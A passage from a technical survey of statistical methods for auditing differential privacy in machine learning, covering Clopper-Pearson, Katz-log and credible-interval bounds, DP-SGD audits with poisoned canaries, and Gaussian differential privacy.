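Jagielski and colleagues write the third step as an upper bound on alpha and a lower bound on the power, which comes to the same thing because power is 1 − beta. (Their prose describes the two bounds the wrong way round, but the algorithm and the proof have them right.)

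Their Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − gamma, the mechanism does not satisfy differential privacy for any epsilon below the reported value. Each upper bound is too low with probability at most gamma/2, so by the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of them is too low is at most gamma. If neither is too low, the true alpha is at most its bound and the true power is at least its bound, so the true ratio of power to alpha is at least the reported ratio. A mechanism with parameter epsilon and delta = 0 cannot have a true ratio above e^epsilon, so epsilon is at least the logarithm of the reported ratio.

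Both error rates need upper bounds because the formula's value falls when either one rises. An auditor who corrected only alpha could still overstate the power.

The auditor does not need lower bounds on the error rates. If the true alpha is much smaller than its upper bound, the true epsilon is larger than the reported lower bound, which is still correct. A two-sided interval uses half of the permitted error probability to guard against this harmless case. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues calculated the effect for an attack that guesses correctly in all of 2,000 trials. At 90% confidence, two-sided intervals certify an epsilon of 5.6 and one-sided bounds certify 5.81.

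They also warn that the upper bounds may not be the worst case when the lower end of an interval is zero, but their example does not show this. It has no false positives in 100 runs and 10 false negatives in another 100. They calculate a minimum of 1.736 at alpha = 0, below the 3.124 that the upper bounds give. The 1.736 comes from the mirror formula alone, because the main formula would divide by zero there. But if alpha were zero and the power 82%, no finite epsilon would hold, so alpha = 0 cannot be the worst case and the bound remains 3.124.

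The union bound does not require the two estimates to be independent. They are independent when the runs are, and an auditor who used this fact could allow each bound a failure probability of 2.53% instead of 2.5% at 95% confidence, which is a very small gain. Also applying the mirror formula does not lower the confidence, because it uses the same two upper bounds.

*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) splits its permitted error equally among four one-sided bounds, on the true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative rates. Two bounds with twice the allowance each would have been enough, because a lower bound on the true positive rate is also an upper bound on the false negative rate, and the true negative and false positive rates are related in the same way.

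### An audit with 1,000 runs on each dataset

Suppose an auditor runs a mechanism 1,000 times on D0 and 1,000 times on D1. The test makes 50 false positives and 400 false negatives. Delta is 0.00001 and the auditor wants 95% confidence, so gamma is 0.05, split into 0.025 for each error rate.

The upper bound on alpha is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(51, 950), which is about 0.0654. The upper bound on beta is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(401, 600), about 0.4311. The main formula then gives

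ln((1 − 0.4311 − 0.00001)/0.0654) = ln(8.70) ≈ 2.16.

The raw rates of 0.05 and 0.4 gave a bound of 2.48, so allowing for chance lowers it by about 0.32. The bound from the mirror formula falls from 0.865 to about 0.77, and the auditor reports the larger bound, 2.16.

Most of the loss comes from alpha. Its upper bound is 31% above the observed rate, which lowers the result by 0.27. Replacing the observed power of 0.6 with its lower bound of 0.569 lowers the result by another 0.05. Alpha is much less certain than the power, in relative terms, because it is estimated from only 50 false positives.

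Quadrupling the number of runs only halves the loss, as is usual in statistics. With 4,000 runs on each dataset and the same observed rates, the bound would rise to about 2.32.

With weak tests, the correction can reduce the bound to zero. Suppose a test makes 40 false positives and 50 false negatives in 100 runs on each dataset. The raw error rates give a bound of 0.22, but the upper confidence bounds on those rates are about 0.50 and 0.60, which add up to more than 1, so the certified epsilon is zero. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes how a visible privacy signal can be lost this way.

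### What the confidence level covers

The 95% means that if the auditor repeated the whole audit many times with fresh randomness, at least 95% of the reported bounds would lie at or below the true epsilon, which stays fixed. Dorseuil and colleagues call this share the *coverage* of the bound. Jagielski and colleagues stress that the guarantee involves no modelling assumptions about the mechanism or the data.

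It requires independent runs and a test that the auditor chose beforehand. Choosing the threshold from the same 2,000 runs would invalidate the 95% confidence level, a common mistake that Dorseuil and colleagues examined in 2026. Independence can also be hard to establish afterwards. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues audited saved outputs of two face generators, but the records of how the images were made were incomplete, so they present their bounds as valid only if the saved images are independent samples.

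The confidence level does not account for the quality of the attack. If the test's true error rates are 5% and 40%, the most it can show is a bound of 2.48, and a hundred times as many runs would only bring the bound closer to that value. A higher bound would require a different threshold, score or canary.

The confidence level also applies to one audit at a time. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues ran 360 experimental settings, each with its own 95% guarantee, and note that about 18 of them could contain a wrong bound. They checked the procedure on synthetic mechanisms with known epsilon. No certified bound exceeded the true epsilon in 14,400 evaluations, but the bound could have exceeded it in only 3,525 of them. In the others, even a test with no errors would have given a bound below the true epsilon.

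### The ceiling set by the number of runs

Even a perfect test certifies only a limited epsilon. Suppose the test makes no errors in T runs on each dataset. The upper bound on each error rate is 1 − (gamma/2)^(1/T), which is close to ln(2/gamma)/T when T is large. Ignoring delta, the main formula gives

epsilon ≥ ln((1 − U)/U) ≈ ln(T/ln(2/gamma)),

where U is that upper bound. With T = 500 and gamma = 0.01, U is about 0.0105 and the result is 4.54. This was the ceiling for all of the audits by Jagielski and colleagues. For the audit with 1,000 runs on each dataset at 95% confidence, the ceiling is 5.60.

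Solving the approximate formula for T gives T ≈ e^epsilon × ln(2/gamma), so each extra unit of epsilon multiplies the number of runs needed by about 2.7. Certifying an epsilon of 8 takes about 11,000 runs on each dataset at 95% confidence and about 15,800 at 99%. If each run trains a model, the two datasets together require about 22,000 or 31,600 models.

Those figures assume that no errors occur, which is unlikely unless the true epsilon is well above 8. If the true epsilon is exactly 8 and delta is 0, the most accurate test the guarantee permits has an alpha of about 0.000335. In 15,800 runs, the test would give about five false positives on average, and it would give none only 0.5% of the time. An auditor therefore needs many more runs than the ceiling formula suggests to certify a value close to the true epsilon.

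However, the test can miss many canaries and still give a high lower bound on epsilon. With 1,000 runs on each dataset and no errors, the bound is 5.60. With 500 false negatives and no false positives, it is still 4.85. A handful of false positives lowers the bound more than those 500 false negatives do.

The ceiling can be very low when samples are small, as in a recent study by Zareian Jahromi and colleagues. They studied FaceFusion, which swaps a face into a photograph, and InstantID, which generates pictures of a person from a reference photograph. Their classifiers guessed which of two people a generated face came from. The final test used only 9 or 10 images of each person from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

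The 40 bounds were meant to hold together with 95% confidence, so each of the 80 upper bounds on error rates was allowed a failure probability of 0.05/80 = 0.000625. Under this correction, the certified epsilon for a classifier that makes no errors is 0 with 10 images per person, 0.454 with 15 and 1.277 with 30. The classifier made no errors on 11 of the 20 CelebA pairs, but the certified epsilon for those pairs was still zero. A single pair tested alone without errors, with 10 images per person, would have given a certified epsilon of 0.81, so both the small samples and the number of pairs contributed to the zero bounds.

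With enough runs, the ceiling no longer matters. Aketi and colleagues audited Private Evolution, which generates synthetic text by using users' private records to vote for public candidate texts. The server receives only noisy vote totals. They inserted texts designed to attract the votes of one canary user, fixed the threshold on separate data, and simulated a million trials with the canary and a million without. This many trials was feasible because a trial does not train a model.

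With that many trials, the highest lower bound a test could certify is about 12. Their best attack certified a lower bound of 1.110, against a claimed epsilon of 1.695. The difference therefore comes almost entirely from the attack or the analysis of the mechanism, rather than from the number of trials.

### Inserting several records

One canary among thousands of records may barely affect a trained model. Jagielski and colleagues therefore also insert k copies of the canary, which makes the two datasets easier to tell apart. D0 and D1 are then no longer neighbours, so the formula needs an adjustment for *group privacy*, the protection that differential privacy gives to k records together.

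With delta = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of an output set by at most e^epsilon, so changing k records can multiply it by at most e^(k × epsilon). The auditor therefore divides the logarithm of the ratio of power to alpha by k. If the 50 false positives and 400 false negatives came from a test with two inserted records, the bound would be about 1.08 instead of 2.16.

With a positive delta, every step also adds a small amount, which the later steps multiply. After k changes the definition becomes

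1 − beta ≤ e^(k × epsilon) × alpha + delta × (e^(k × epsilon) − 1)/(e^epsilon − 1).

Epsilon now appears in several places, and no simple logarithm isolates it. Writing x for e^epsilon, multiplying by x − 1 and collecting the terms gives a polynomial condition:

alpha × x^(k+1) − (alpha − delta) × x^k − (1 − beta) × x + (1 − beta − delta) ≥ 0.

The auditor substitutes the upper bounds on alpha and beta and finds the x above 1 at which the left side is zero. The logarithm of that x is the lower bound on epsilon. Jagielski and colleagues prove that exactly one such x exists whenever the power exceeds alpha + k × delta. For k = 1, the polynomial factors into (x − 1) × (alpha × x − (1 − beta − delta)), and the root above 1 is the familiar (1 − beta − delta)/alpha.

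A delta of 0.00001 makes almost no difference in the two-record example, but it matters more when alpha is tiny. Jagielski and colleagues note that their simpler procedure, which sets delta to 0, shows only that the mechanism is not purely differentially private at the reported epsilon. The mechanism might still satisfy differential privacy with half that epsilon and a very small delta. They judged the effect on their results to be small because their estimated probabilities were never too close to zero.

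Doubling the number of copies, k, raises the bound only if it more than doubles the logarithm of the ratio. The highest bound the test can give also falls as k grows. With 500 runs on each dataset at 99% confidence, it is 4.54 for one copy and 0.57 for eight.

### The audits of DP-SGD

Jagielski and colleagues applied the procedure to DP-SGD on three datasets, which they cut down so that they could train thousands of models. They kept two classes from Fashion-MNIST (T-shirts and trousers), two from CIFAR-10 (airplanes and automobiles), and 10,000 training records from Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records in 100 categories. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression model and a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units.

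Their canary started from *backdoor poisoning*, in which an attacker plants altered training examples, such as pictures with a white square in the corner, so that the model learns to react to the square. Such attacks rely on examples with very large gradients, which clipping shrinks.

Their own attack, ClipBKD, computes the direction in which the training data vary least and places a poisoned example along it, at about the same length as an ordinary example. Ordinary training moves the model very little in that direction, so even a clipped gradient from the poisoned example leaves a detectable trace. The example gets the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The score measures how strongly the trained model associates the poisoned example with this false label, compared with a blank input.

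For each audit, they trained 500 models on the clean dataset and 500 on the poisoned one, and used these only to choose the threshold. They then trained another 500 of each to count the errors. A single bound at 99% confidence therefore took 2,000 models.

For the neural network on Purchase-100 with a claimed epsilon of 4, ClipBKD certified a lower bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 from the older membership inference attack. A better proof could therefore reduce the claimed value by a factor of at most 8.7. For most of the settings with a finite claimed epsilon, the gap between the two bounds was less than a factor of 12.3. Earlier improvements in the analysis of DP-SGD had lowered the upper bound by factors of more than 1,000 in total, and Jagielski and colleagues concluded that gains on that scale were no longer possible.

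Jagielski and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 poisoned records and reported the best of the four bounds, which they describe as valid with 99% confidence. That confidence applies to each bound separately. If they picked the best after seeing all four, the union bound guarantees only 96% confidence for the one they reported. This small difference does not affect the conclusions.

Another experiment varied how training starts. A neural network usually starts with random parameters, but the privacy analysis of DP-SGD holds for any fixed starting point, so this randomness does not lower the epsilon it gives. The table below shows the certified epsilon for the Fashion-MNIST network with a clipping length of 1.

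| Claimed epsilon | Certified, same initial parameters every time | Certified, usual random initial parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| no noise, so no finite value | 4.54 | 0.42 |

With fixed initial parameters and no noise, the test made no errors, and the audit gave a lower bound on epsilon of 4.54, the highest it could certify. With random initial parameters, the same attack gave a bound of only 0.42, because random initialization makes the final model vary from run to run, and this makes the canary's effect harder to detect.

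With random initial parameters and a claimed epsilon of 4, the certified value also rose from 0.08 to 0.54 as the clipping length increased from 0.5 to 2. Changing the clipping length doesn't change the claimed epsilon, because DP-SGD scales its noise to the clipping length. The certified value may have risen because a longer clipped gradient moves the model further relative to the random differences between starting points.

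The amount this attack could detect varied widely between settings with the same claimed epsilon, even though all of the Fashion-MNIST models had a training accuracy of 96% to 98%. Random initial parameters may protect people's records, or a stronger attack might succeed despite them. The 2020 audits could not show which explanation was right, because the attacker saw only the final model and could influence training only through a few poisoned records.

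## 2021 to 2022: Large audits and narrower intervals

In 2021 and 2022 researchers worked on two weaknesses of the earlier audits, weak attacks and too few runs. Some gave the attacker more power or trained many more models, up to 200,000 for a single bound. Others kept the number of runs the same and changed the statistics, because two separate Clopper-Pearson bounds give a looser bound on epsilon than the confidence level requires.

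### Six attackers against DP-SGD

The proof behind DP-SGD's claimed epsilon allows for an attacker who can see every intermediate model, insert a gradient of their choice at any step, and pick the rest of the dataset. The attacker in the 2020 audits had none of these powers. Nasr and colleagues set out to measure how much each one matters.

They split the attacker in the distinguishing game into two algorithms. The Crafter builds the two datasets, and the Distinguisher guesses which one the trainer used from whatever the trainer reveals. By varying the two algorithms, they obtained six attackers of increasing strength:

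- The API access attacker adds an ordinary example and guesses D1 if the final model's loss on it is low.
- The static poison attacker trains shadow models and alters an example step by step to raise their loss on it, so that a model trained on the result differs noticeably from one that never saw it.
- The intermediate attacker uses the same poisoned example but measures its loss on every model produced during training, and takes the maximum or the average.
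- The adaptive attacker inserts a new example at each step, designed to change the model's loss on a separate query example.
- The gradient attacker skips examples altogether. The Crafter finds the parameters that moved least in the early steps and inserts a gradient of the full clipping length along them, with alternating signs. The Distinguisher looks for this watermark in the weights.
- The dataset attacker inserts the same watermark and also chooses everything else. The Crafter fills the dataset with inputs that carry whatever labels the untrained model already gives them, so their gradients are close to zero, and sets the learning rate to zero so that the model never moves. Only the watermark and the noise remain.

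The last attacker is a fair test of the guarantee because the guarantee covers every dataset and every choice of settings, including a learning rate of zero, which nobody would use to train a model.

| Attacker | Sees | Controls | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Final model's outputs | One ordinary example | 0.31 (claimed 4, CIFAR-10) |
| Static poison | Final model | One crafted example | Slightly weaker than the intermediate attacker |
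| Intermediate | All models | One crafted example | 0.25 (claimed 2, Purchase) |
| Adaptive | All models | A new example at each step | 0.37 (claimed 2, Purchase) |
| Gradient | All models | A gradient at each step | 0.3 (claimed 1) |
| Dataset | All models | Gradients and the rest of the data | 3.6 (claimed 4) |

The same ordering holds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at a claimed epsilon of 2. The API access attacker did no better than chance, and the dataset attacker's lower bound came close to the claimed value.

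Nasr and colleagues concluded that a better proof could lower DP-SGD's epsilon only if it also restricted the attacker. They thought the most promising restriction was to let the attacker choose examples but not gradients. Hiding the intermediate models looked less useful, since seeing them had barely helped the attacker. In federated learning, participants send in gradients and see each model update, so an attacker can have most of these powers.

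The paper is less clear about how much the dataset matters. According to the results section, the worst-case dataset significantly improves the attack because it removes the random variation that other people's gradients add. In the conclusion, the same attacker is "only marginally more effective" than one working on real data. The conclusion also describes the gradient attacker's 0.3 against a claimed 1 as almost tight, which is generous. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) supports the view that ordinary data offer little extra protection. It reached nearly the claimed epsilon on ordinary datasets with inserted gradients and a different statistical method.

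Most of the 2021 experiments used 1,000 runs, which was too few to show much about a weak attack, although the API access attacks alone took 3,000 GPU hours. On CIFAR-10 with a claimed epsilon of 4, the API access attack had a power of 1.7% and an alpha of 0.2%. These rates give an epsilon of 2.14, but the certified bound was 0.31 because it corrects for sampling error. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, an alpha of 0.2% means two false positives, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.72%.

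The bound of 3.6 for the dataset attacker seems too high to have come from 1,000 runs on each dataset. With that many runs, even the most revealing mechanism that satisfies epsilon = 4 would typically give a certified bound of only about 3.5, and Gaussian noise would give a much lower one. The figure therefore probably comes from far more runs, which would have taken little compute because there is no model to train when the learning rate is zero.

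The paper describes its canary as a random example. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues could not replicate the results with random examples, and learned from the original researchers that the published figures were for worst-case examples. The realistic attacker, the weakest in the table, is therefore somewhat stronger than the paper's description suggests.

### Finding a bug with 200,000 models

A lower bound above the claimed epsilon proves that the privacy claim is wrong, and in 2022 an audit of a published training method produced one. *Debugging Differential Privacy*, by Florian Tramèr and five colleagues at Google, examines Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that another group had just released with its code. DP-SGD clips each example's finished gradient, while Backpropagation Clipping clips each layer's input and the error signal that comes back to it, which limits the product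 of the two. The released code trained a model to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed epsilon of 0.21 at delta = 0.00001. The auditors calculated that this beat the previous best by a factor of 30.

Their canary was a test image with a wrong label and a small checkerboard in one corner. To choose the image, they tried 25 candidates and trained 1,000 models on each. They trained another 2,000 models to choose a loss threshold, then discarded all of these models. For the audit, they trained 100,000 new models on MNIST and 100,000 on MNIST plus the canary.

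The test gave 174 false positives and 4,922 true positives, an alpha of 0.174% and a power of 4.922%. The raw rates give an epsilon of 3.34. With a permitted error of one in ten billion, the Clopper-Pearson bounds were 0.274% for alpha and 4.491% for the power, which gives

ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) ≈ 2.79.

This bound is 13 times the claimed value. At the usual 95% confidence, the same counts would have given about 3.17. Because the counts were large, requiring near-certainty lowered the bound by less than 0.4. The team also acknowledged that it had trained far more models than it needed, since 1,000 would have been enough to reject 0.21 with 99% confidence and would have taken about eight GPU hours.

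The code added noise that was 4,096 times too small. The training loss is an average over a batch of 4,096 examples, so the error signal for each example has already been divided by the batch size. The code clipped that signal, then divided by the batch size a second time when it calculated the noise from the clipping limit. The method's creators accepted the finding and increased the noise. Tramèr and his colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest checking that the gradient of a whole batch is never longer than the batch size times the claimed effect of one example.

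Because the noise was so far below its proper level, the true epsilon is probably much higher than 2.79. The audit measured only the leakage that one mislabelled digit and a loss threshold could reveal, though that was enough to show a problem.

Clopper-Pearson bounds also correctly handle the paper's example of one true positive and no false positives, for which the raw epsilon is infinite. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, the lower bound on power is only 0.0025% and the upper bound on alpha is 0.37%, so the certified epsilon is 0.

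### Why two separate bounds waste confidence

Few auditors can train 200,000 models, so the alternative is a correction that reduces the raw estimate by less. The audit in the last section had 1,000 runs on each dataset, with 50 false positives and 400 false negatives. Its raw error rates gave an epsilon estimate of 2.48, and its certified lower bound was 2.16.

The Clopper-Pearson upper bounds in that audit are 0.0654 for alpha and 0.4311 for beta. They define a rectangle of error rates with one corner at the origin. A rectangle built this way contains the true pair of error rates in at least 95% of audits. The formula for epsilon uses the opposite corner, where alpha and beta both equal their upper bounds. But alpha and beta are estimated from separate runs, so chance is much less likely to make both estimates too low by that much than to make one of them too low by that much.

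The spare confidence arises because the bound can be correct even when the true rates fall outside the rectangle. On the line from the top left of the square, at (0, 1 − delta), through the far corner of the rectangle, epsilon is 2.16. Every point below this line corresponds to a larger epsilon, including many points outside the rectangle. One is alpha = 0.03 with beta = 0.7, which gives an epsilon of 2.30, so the reported bound of 2.16 would still be correct if these were the true rates.

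An auditor who asks for 95% confidence therefore gets about 99%. If the true rates are exactly 5% and 40%, the reported bound exceeds 2.48 in only about 1% of audits, although the confidence level permits 5%. A method that used the whole 5% would report about 2.25 from the same counts. To get 2.25 from two Clopper-Pearson bounds, the auditor would need twice as many runs, about 2,000 on each dataset.

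### The Katz-log interval

When delta = 0, the main formula is the logarithm of the ratio of two proportions, the power and alpha. Medical statisticians have long needed confidence intervals for such ratios, for instance to compare how often a disease occurs in two groups, and Katz and three colleagues published a simple one in 1978. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) introduced it to privacy audits in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*.

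The method treats the logarithm of the observed ratio as approximately normal, as *Differentially private ratio statistics* (2025) explains. With n1 true positives and n0 false positives in N runs on each dataset, its standard error is about

√(1/n1 + 1/n0 − 2/N).

For 600 true positives and 50 false positives in 1,000 runs, the standard error is 0.140. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.48, so subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% bound of 2.25. Lu and colleagues subtract 1.96 standard errors, as for a two-sided interval, and get 2.21. Both improve on the 2.16 from the Clopper-Pearson bounds. As with those bounds, most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 false positives.

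In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, the Katz-log interval contained the true ratio about 95% of the time, as intended, while the Clopper-Pearson method was very conservative. They explain that combining two bounds at level 0.05 leaves an error probability of the order of 0.05², or 0.25%. In the example above, the error probability is about 1%, so the method is still conservative, but less so than they estimate.

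They used the interval to audit logistic regression, naive Bayes, random forests and DP-SGD. Their score was the output of a classifier trained to tell from a summary of the whole model which dataset the model was trained on, rather than a single loss. The simpler models train quickly, so they could do 10,000 runs on each dataset to design the test and another 10,000 on each to measure it. For DP-SGD they had 500.

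The audits found that the naive Bayes classifier in IBM's diffprivlib library released noisy class counts but forced them to add up to the exact number of records. Adding one record therefore always changed the total, so no finite epsilon held. The random forest's lower bound also exceeded its claimed epsilon, but the team found that this was because the claim was for adding or removing a record, whereas their audit had changed one.

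In 2023, Nasr and colleagues objected that the interval for (1 − beta)/alpha may not cover (1 − beta − delta)/alpha, the smaller quantity that the main formula uses when delta is positive. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by setting delta to 0, because they considered their deltas too small to measure. Strictly, their bounds therefore apply only to pure differential privacy, like those from the simpler procedure of Jagielski and colleagues.

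The objection is correct but usually easy to meet. Subtracting delta multiplies the ratio by 1 − delta/(1 − beta), so even a rough lower bound on the power is enough to limit the correction. If the power is at least 0.5 and delta is 0.00001, the correction lowers the bound on epsilon by at most about 0.00002. The lower bound on the power needs only a tiny share of the permitted error. Delta is a problem only for a test whose power is not much larger than delta, and such a test has very few true positives.

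Small counts are a more practical limitation. The Katz-log interval's normal approximation is weakest when either count is small, and its formula divides by zero when there are no false positives. The best result it can handle is therefore one false positive and no misses. With 1,000 runs on each dataset and the 1.96 multiplier, this gives a lower bound on epsilon of 4.95, compared with 5.60 from Clopper-Pearson bounds for a test with no errors. The Katz-log interval gives higher lower bounds than Clopper-Pearson in the middle of the range, but lower ones at the top.

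### Credible intervals

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues made a more radical change in a paper that they posted in 2022 and published in 2023. They treat alpha and beta as uncertain quantities with probability distributions, and derive a distribution for epsilon from them. The method has four steps:

1. Before seeing any data, give alpha and beta each a *prior* distribution. They chose Beta(½, ½), known as the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use when they have no particular information about a proportion.
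2. After x errors in n runs, update each prior to a *posterior* distribution, Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). The runs on the two datasets are independent, so multiplying the two posteriors gives a joint distribution, a cloud of probability over the square of error rates.
3. For each epsilon, calculate how much of the cloud lies inside the privacy region for that epsilon and delta. The region grows with epsilon, so this share rises with it. Read the share as the probability that epsilon is at most that value.
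4. Report the values at which the share reaches 5% and 95%. These are the ends of a 90% *credible interval*.

This method removes the rectangle because it measures probability along the edges of the privacy region itself. It also handles a positive delta, which the region already includes. For the audit with 50 false positives and 400 false negatives, the lower end of the interval for epsilon is about 2.26, almost the same as the Katz-log bound.

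The upper end of the interval describes how well this particular attack could have done. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that it does not limit what a stronger attack could achieve. Only the lower end is evidence about the mechanism's epsilon.

Credible intervals need far fewer trials when the counts are moderate. In a simulation of an attack that guesses correctly 60% of the time, Clopper-Pearson bounds needed about 1,500 trials to estimate epsilon to within 0.15, and the credible interval needed just over 500. For a language model fine-tuned without privacy on SST2, a dataset of sentences labelled as positive or negative, 1,000 trials gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of [0.60, 3.3] and a credible interval of [1.08, 2.7].

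The team trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers with a claimed epsilon of 10 and chose canaries that models memorise especially well. From 1,000 trials, the Clopper-Pearson method gave the interval [0, infinity), which rules out no value of epsilon, while the credible interval was [0.15, 6.4].

The counts behind this result make it much less impressive. In 999 of the 1,000 trials, the attack guessed that the canary was in the training data. In the remaining trial it guessed, correctly, that the canary was absent. The raw epsilon is infinite because none of the "absent" guesses was wrong, but there was only one such guess, which is almost no evidence. *Debugging Differential Privacy* gives the same example with the two datasets exchanged.

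Another row in the same table reports a variant of the experiment in which the attack guessed "present" in all 1,000 trials. A test that always gives the same answer cannot distinguish anything, so both formulas for epsilon give 0. Yet the credible interval was [0.098, 5.9], nearly the same as before. Almost all of the earlier interval's width, and most of its lower end, therefore came from the prior rather than the attack.

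The lower end is above zero because an epsilon of 0 corresponds to a strip along the diagonal of the square that is only about as wide as delta. A smooth probability distribution has almost no mass in so thin a strip, so its 5% point nearly always falls at a positive epsilon. In the average-case audit of the same CIFAR-10 models, the attack did slightly worse than guessing, with a power of 35.9% and an alpha of 36.6%, but the lower end was still 0.0054. The method would also give a positive lower bound for a mechanism that ignored its input. That bound would be wrong because the true epsilon is 0, though the error is usually small.

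### What a credible interval promises

A confidence level describes how often a bound holds over repeated audits, whereas a 90% credible interval contains 90% of the posterior probability, given one set of counts and a prior. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues claim that their interval has "exactly the nominal coverage, barring numerical error". This is true of the posterior probability by construction, and it would be true on average over repeated audits if alpha and beta were drawn from the Jeffreys prior each time. But an auditor tests one mechanism with fixed error rates, and the interval's coverage at those rates may be below the nominal level.

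Nasr and colleagues made a milder version of this point in 2023, when they said the comparison with Clopper-Pearson bounds might be "slightly unfair" because the two are different statements about uncertainty. They also doubted that a numerical approximation of the integral in step 3 gives a sound lower bound. This doubt seems minor, since a computer can evaluate this kind of two-dimensional integral very accurately.

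A simulation with known epsilon could measure how often the lower end of the interval is above the true value. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used simulations to compare interval widths instead. In 2026, Dorseuil and colleagues measured coverage for several other methods but left credible intervals to future work.

If a test makes no errors in 1,000 runs on each dataset, the 5% point of the posterior is about 7.2, compared with 5.60 from Clopper-Pearson bounds at 95% confidence. For randomised response with a true epsilon of 7, each error rate is 0.091%, and the test makes no errors in all 2,000 runs about 16% of the time. In each of those audits, the posterior gives a lower bound of about 7.2, which exceeds the true epsilon. A bound with 95% confidence should fail at most 5% of the time.

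Credible intervals are therefore least reliable when an attack finds nothing or makes no mistakes, which is also where they appear to gain the most. With dozens of errors of each kind, the prior hardly matters and the lower end of the interval is close to a true 95% bound. Auditors have mostly kept using the older Clopper-Pearson bounds. The survey by Annamalai and colleagues lists more than 20 works that use them, five that use credible intervals, two that use the Katz-log interval and six that report no confidence level.

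### Several canaries in each model

Better statistics reduced the number of trials needed, but each trial still required a trained model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tried a shortcut from earlier work on a weaker form of privacy. For each training run, they created m pairs of canaries, added one randomly chosen canary from each pair to the training data, and treated the m guesses as m separate trials. With m = 100, a thousand trials need only ten models.

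Guesses about the same model are not independent, so the intervals are no longer justified, and the team could only check whether the results stayed the same as m changed. For the private CIFAR-10 models with memorable canaries, the distributions for m = 10 and m = 100 were within 0.05 of the one for m = 1, which the team took as support for the shortcut. But this agreement is not surprising, because the attack gave the same answer in all or nearly all trials of these audits, so none of them contained much information about epsilon.

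The language model trained without privacy is a better test because the attack worked on it. The lower end of the interval fell from 1.08 with one pair per model to 0.96 with ten, 0.88 with a hundred and 0.62 with all thousand pairs in a single model. Using a single model reduced training by a factor of a thousand but lowered the bound by about two fifths, and there was no proof that the resulting bound was valid.

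## From 2023: Assuming a Gaussian trade-off between the two errors

With the main formula, certifying an epsilon of 8 takes at least 11,000 error-free runs on each dataset. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported a lower bound of 5.8 for a model with a claimed epsilon of 8, using about 5,000 trials that took as much compute as two training runs. They assumed that alpha and beta follow the trade-off curve for a test between two normal distributions. This assumption is sound for a mechanism that adds Gaussian noise and does little else. For other mechanisms, it can produce an epsilon several times the true value.

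### Trade-off functions

The *trade-off function* of a pair of neighbouring datasets gives the smallest beta that any test can reach at each alpha. *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, by Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su, bases a definition of privacy on this function. It shows that a function is the trade-off function of some pair of distributions exactly when it is convex and continuous, never increases, and never exceeds 1 − alpha, the line of random guessing. Trade-off functions are convex because a tester can choose randomly between two tests and so reach any point on the line between them.

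A mechanism satisfies *f-differential privacy* if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the trade-off function lies on or above a given curve f. The ordinary definition of differential privacy is the special case in which f is the lower boundary of the privacy region.

A mechanism's full trade-off function can describe its privacy much better than a single pair of epsilon and delta. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a DP-SGD run of 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10. Someone who knows only the run's epsilon at delta = 0.00001 cannot rule out an attack with an alpha of 10% and a power of 99.95%. The full trade-off function limits the power to 61% at the same alpha. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) similarly argues that auditing a single pair gives only a local view, while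 testing against the whole curve can find violations at several scales at once.

Dong, Roth and Su pay special attention to one family of curves. Suppose a tester sees one number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and has to guess whether its mean is 0 or mu. The best test guesses mu when the number is above some threshold z. Its alpha is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and its beta is Φ(z − mu). Eliminating z gives

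beta = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − alpha) − mu),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A mechanism satisfies *mu-Gaussian differential privacy*, or mu-GDP, if no test on any neighbouring pair gets below this curve. Dong, Roth and Su consider a mu of 0.5 reasonably private and a mu of 3 hardly private at all, since a tester could then keep both error rates at about 7%.

This description is exact for Gaussian noise. If the hospital added normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to its count, the published count would have a mean of 100 or 101. These means are half a standard deviation apart, so the smallest mu for which the published count would satisfy mu-GDP is 0.5.

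A mu also determines an epsilon for every delta. At the point epsilon/mu + mu/2, the normal density centred on mu is exactly e^epsilon times as high as the one centred on 0, and beyond that point the ratio is larger. The outputs beyond it are therefore the worst set for the definition of differential privacy, and the delta they require is

delta = Φ(−epsilon/mu + mu/2) − e^epsilon × Φ(−epsilon/mu − mu/2).

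The equation can't be solved for epsilon algebraically, but a computer can easily solve it numerically. In a conversion table by Gomez and colleagues for delta = 0.00001, a mu of 0.50 corresponds to an epsilon of 2, 0.92 to 4, and 1.67 to 8.

### From error counts to mu to epsilon

Nasr and colleagues count errors in the usual way and calculate Clopper-Pearson upper bounds on alpha and beta. They then solve the Gaussian curve for mu:

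mu ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − alpha) − Φ⁻¹(beta).

The last step converts this mu to an epsilon at the chosen delta.

In the audit with 50 false positives and 400 false negatives, the upper bounds on the false positive and false negative rates were 0.0654 and 0.4311. Φ⁻¹(0.9346) is 1.51 and Φ⁻¹(0.4311) is −0.17, so mu is at least 1.68. At delta = 0.00001, this converts to a lower bound on epsilon of about 8.1. The main formula gave 2.16 from the same counts.

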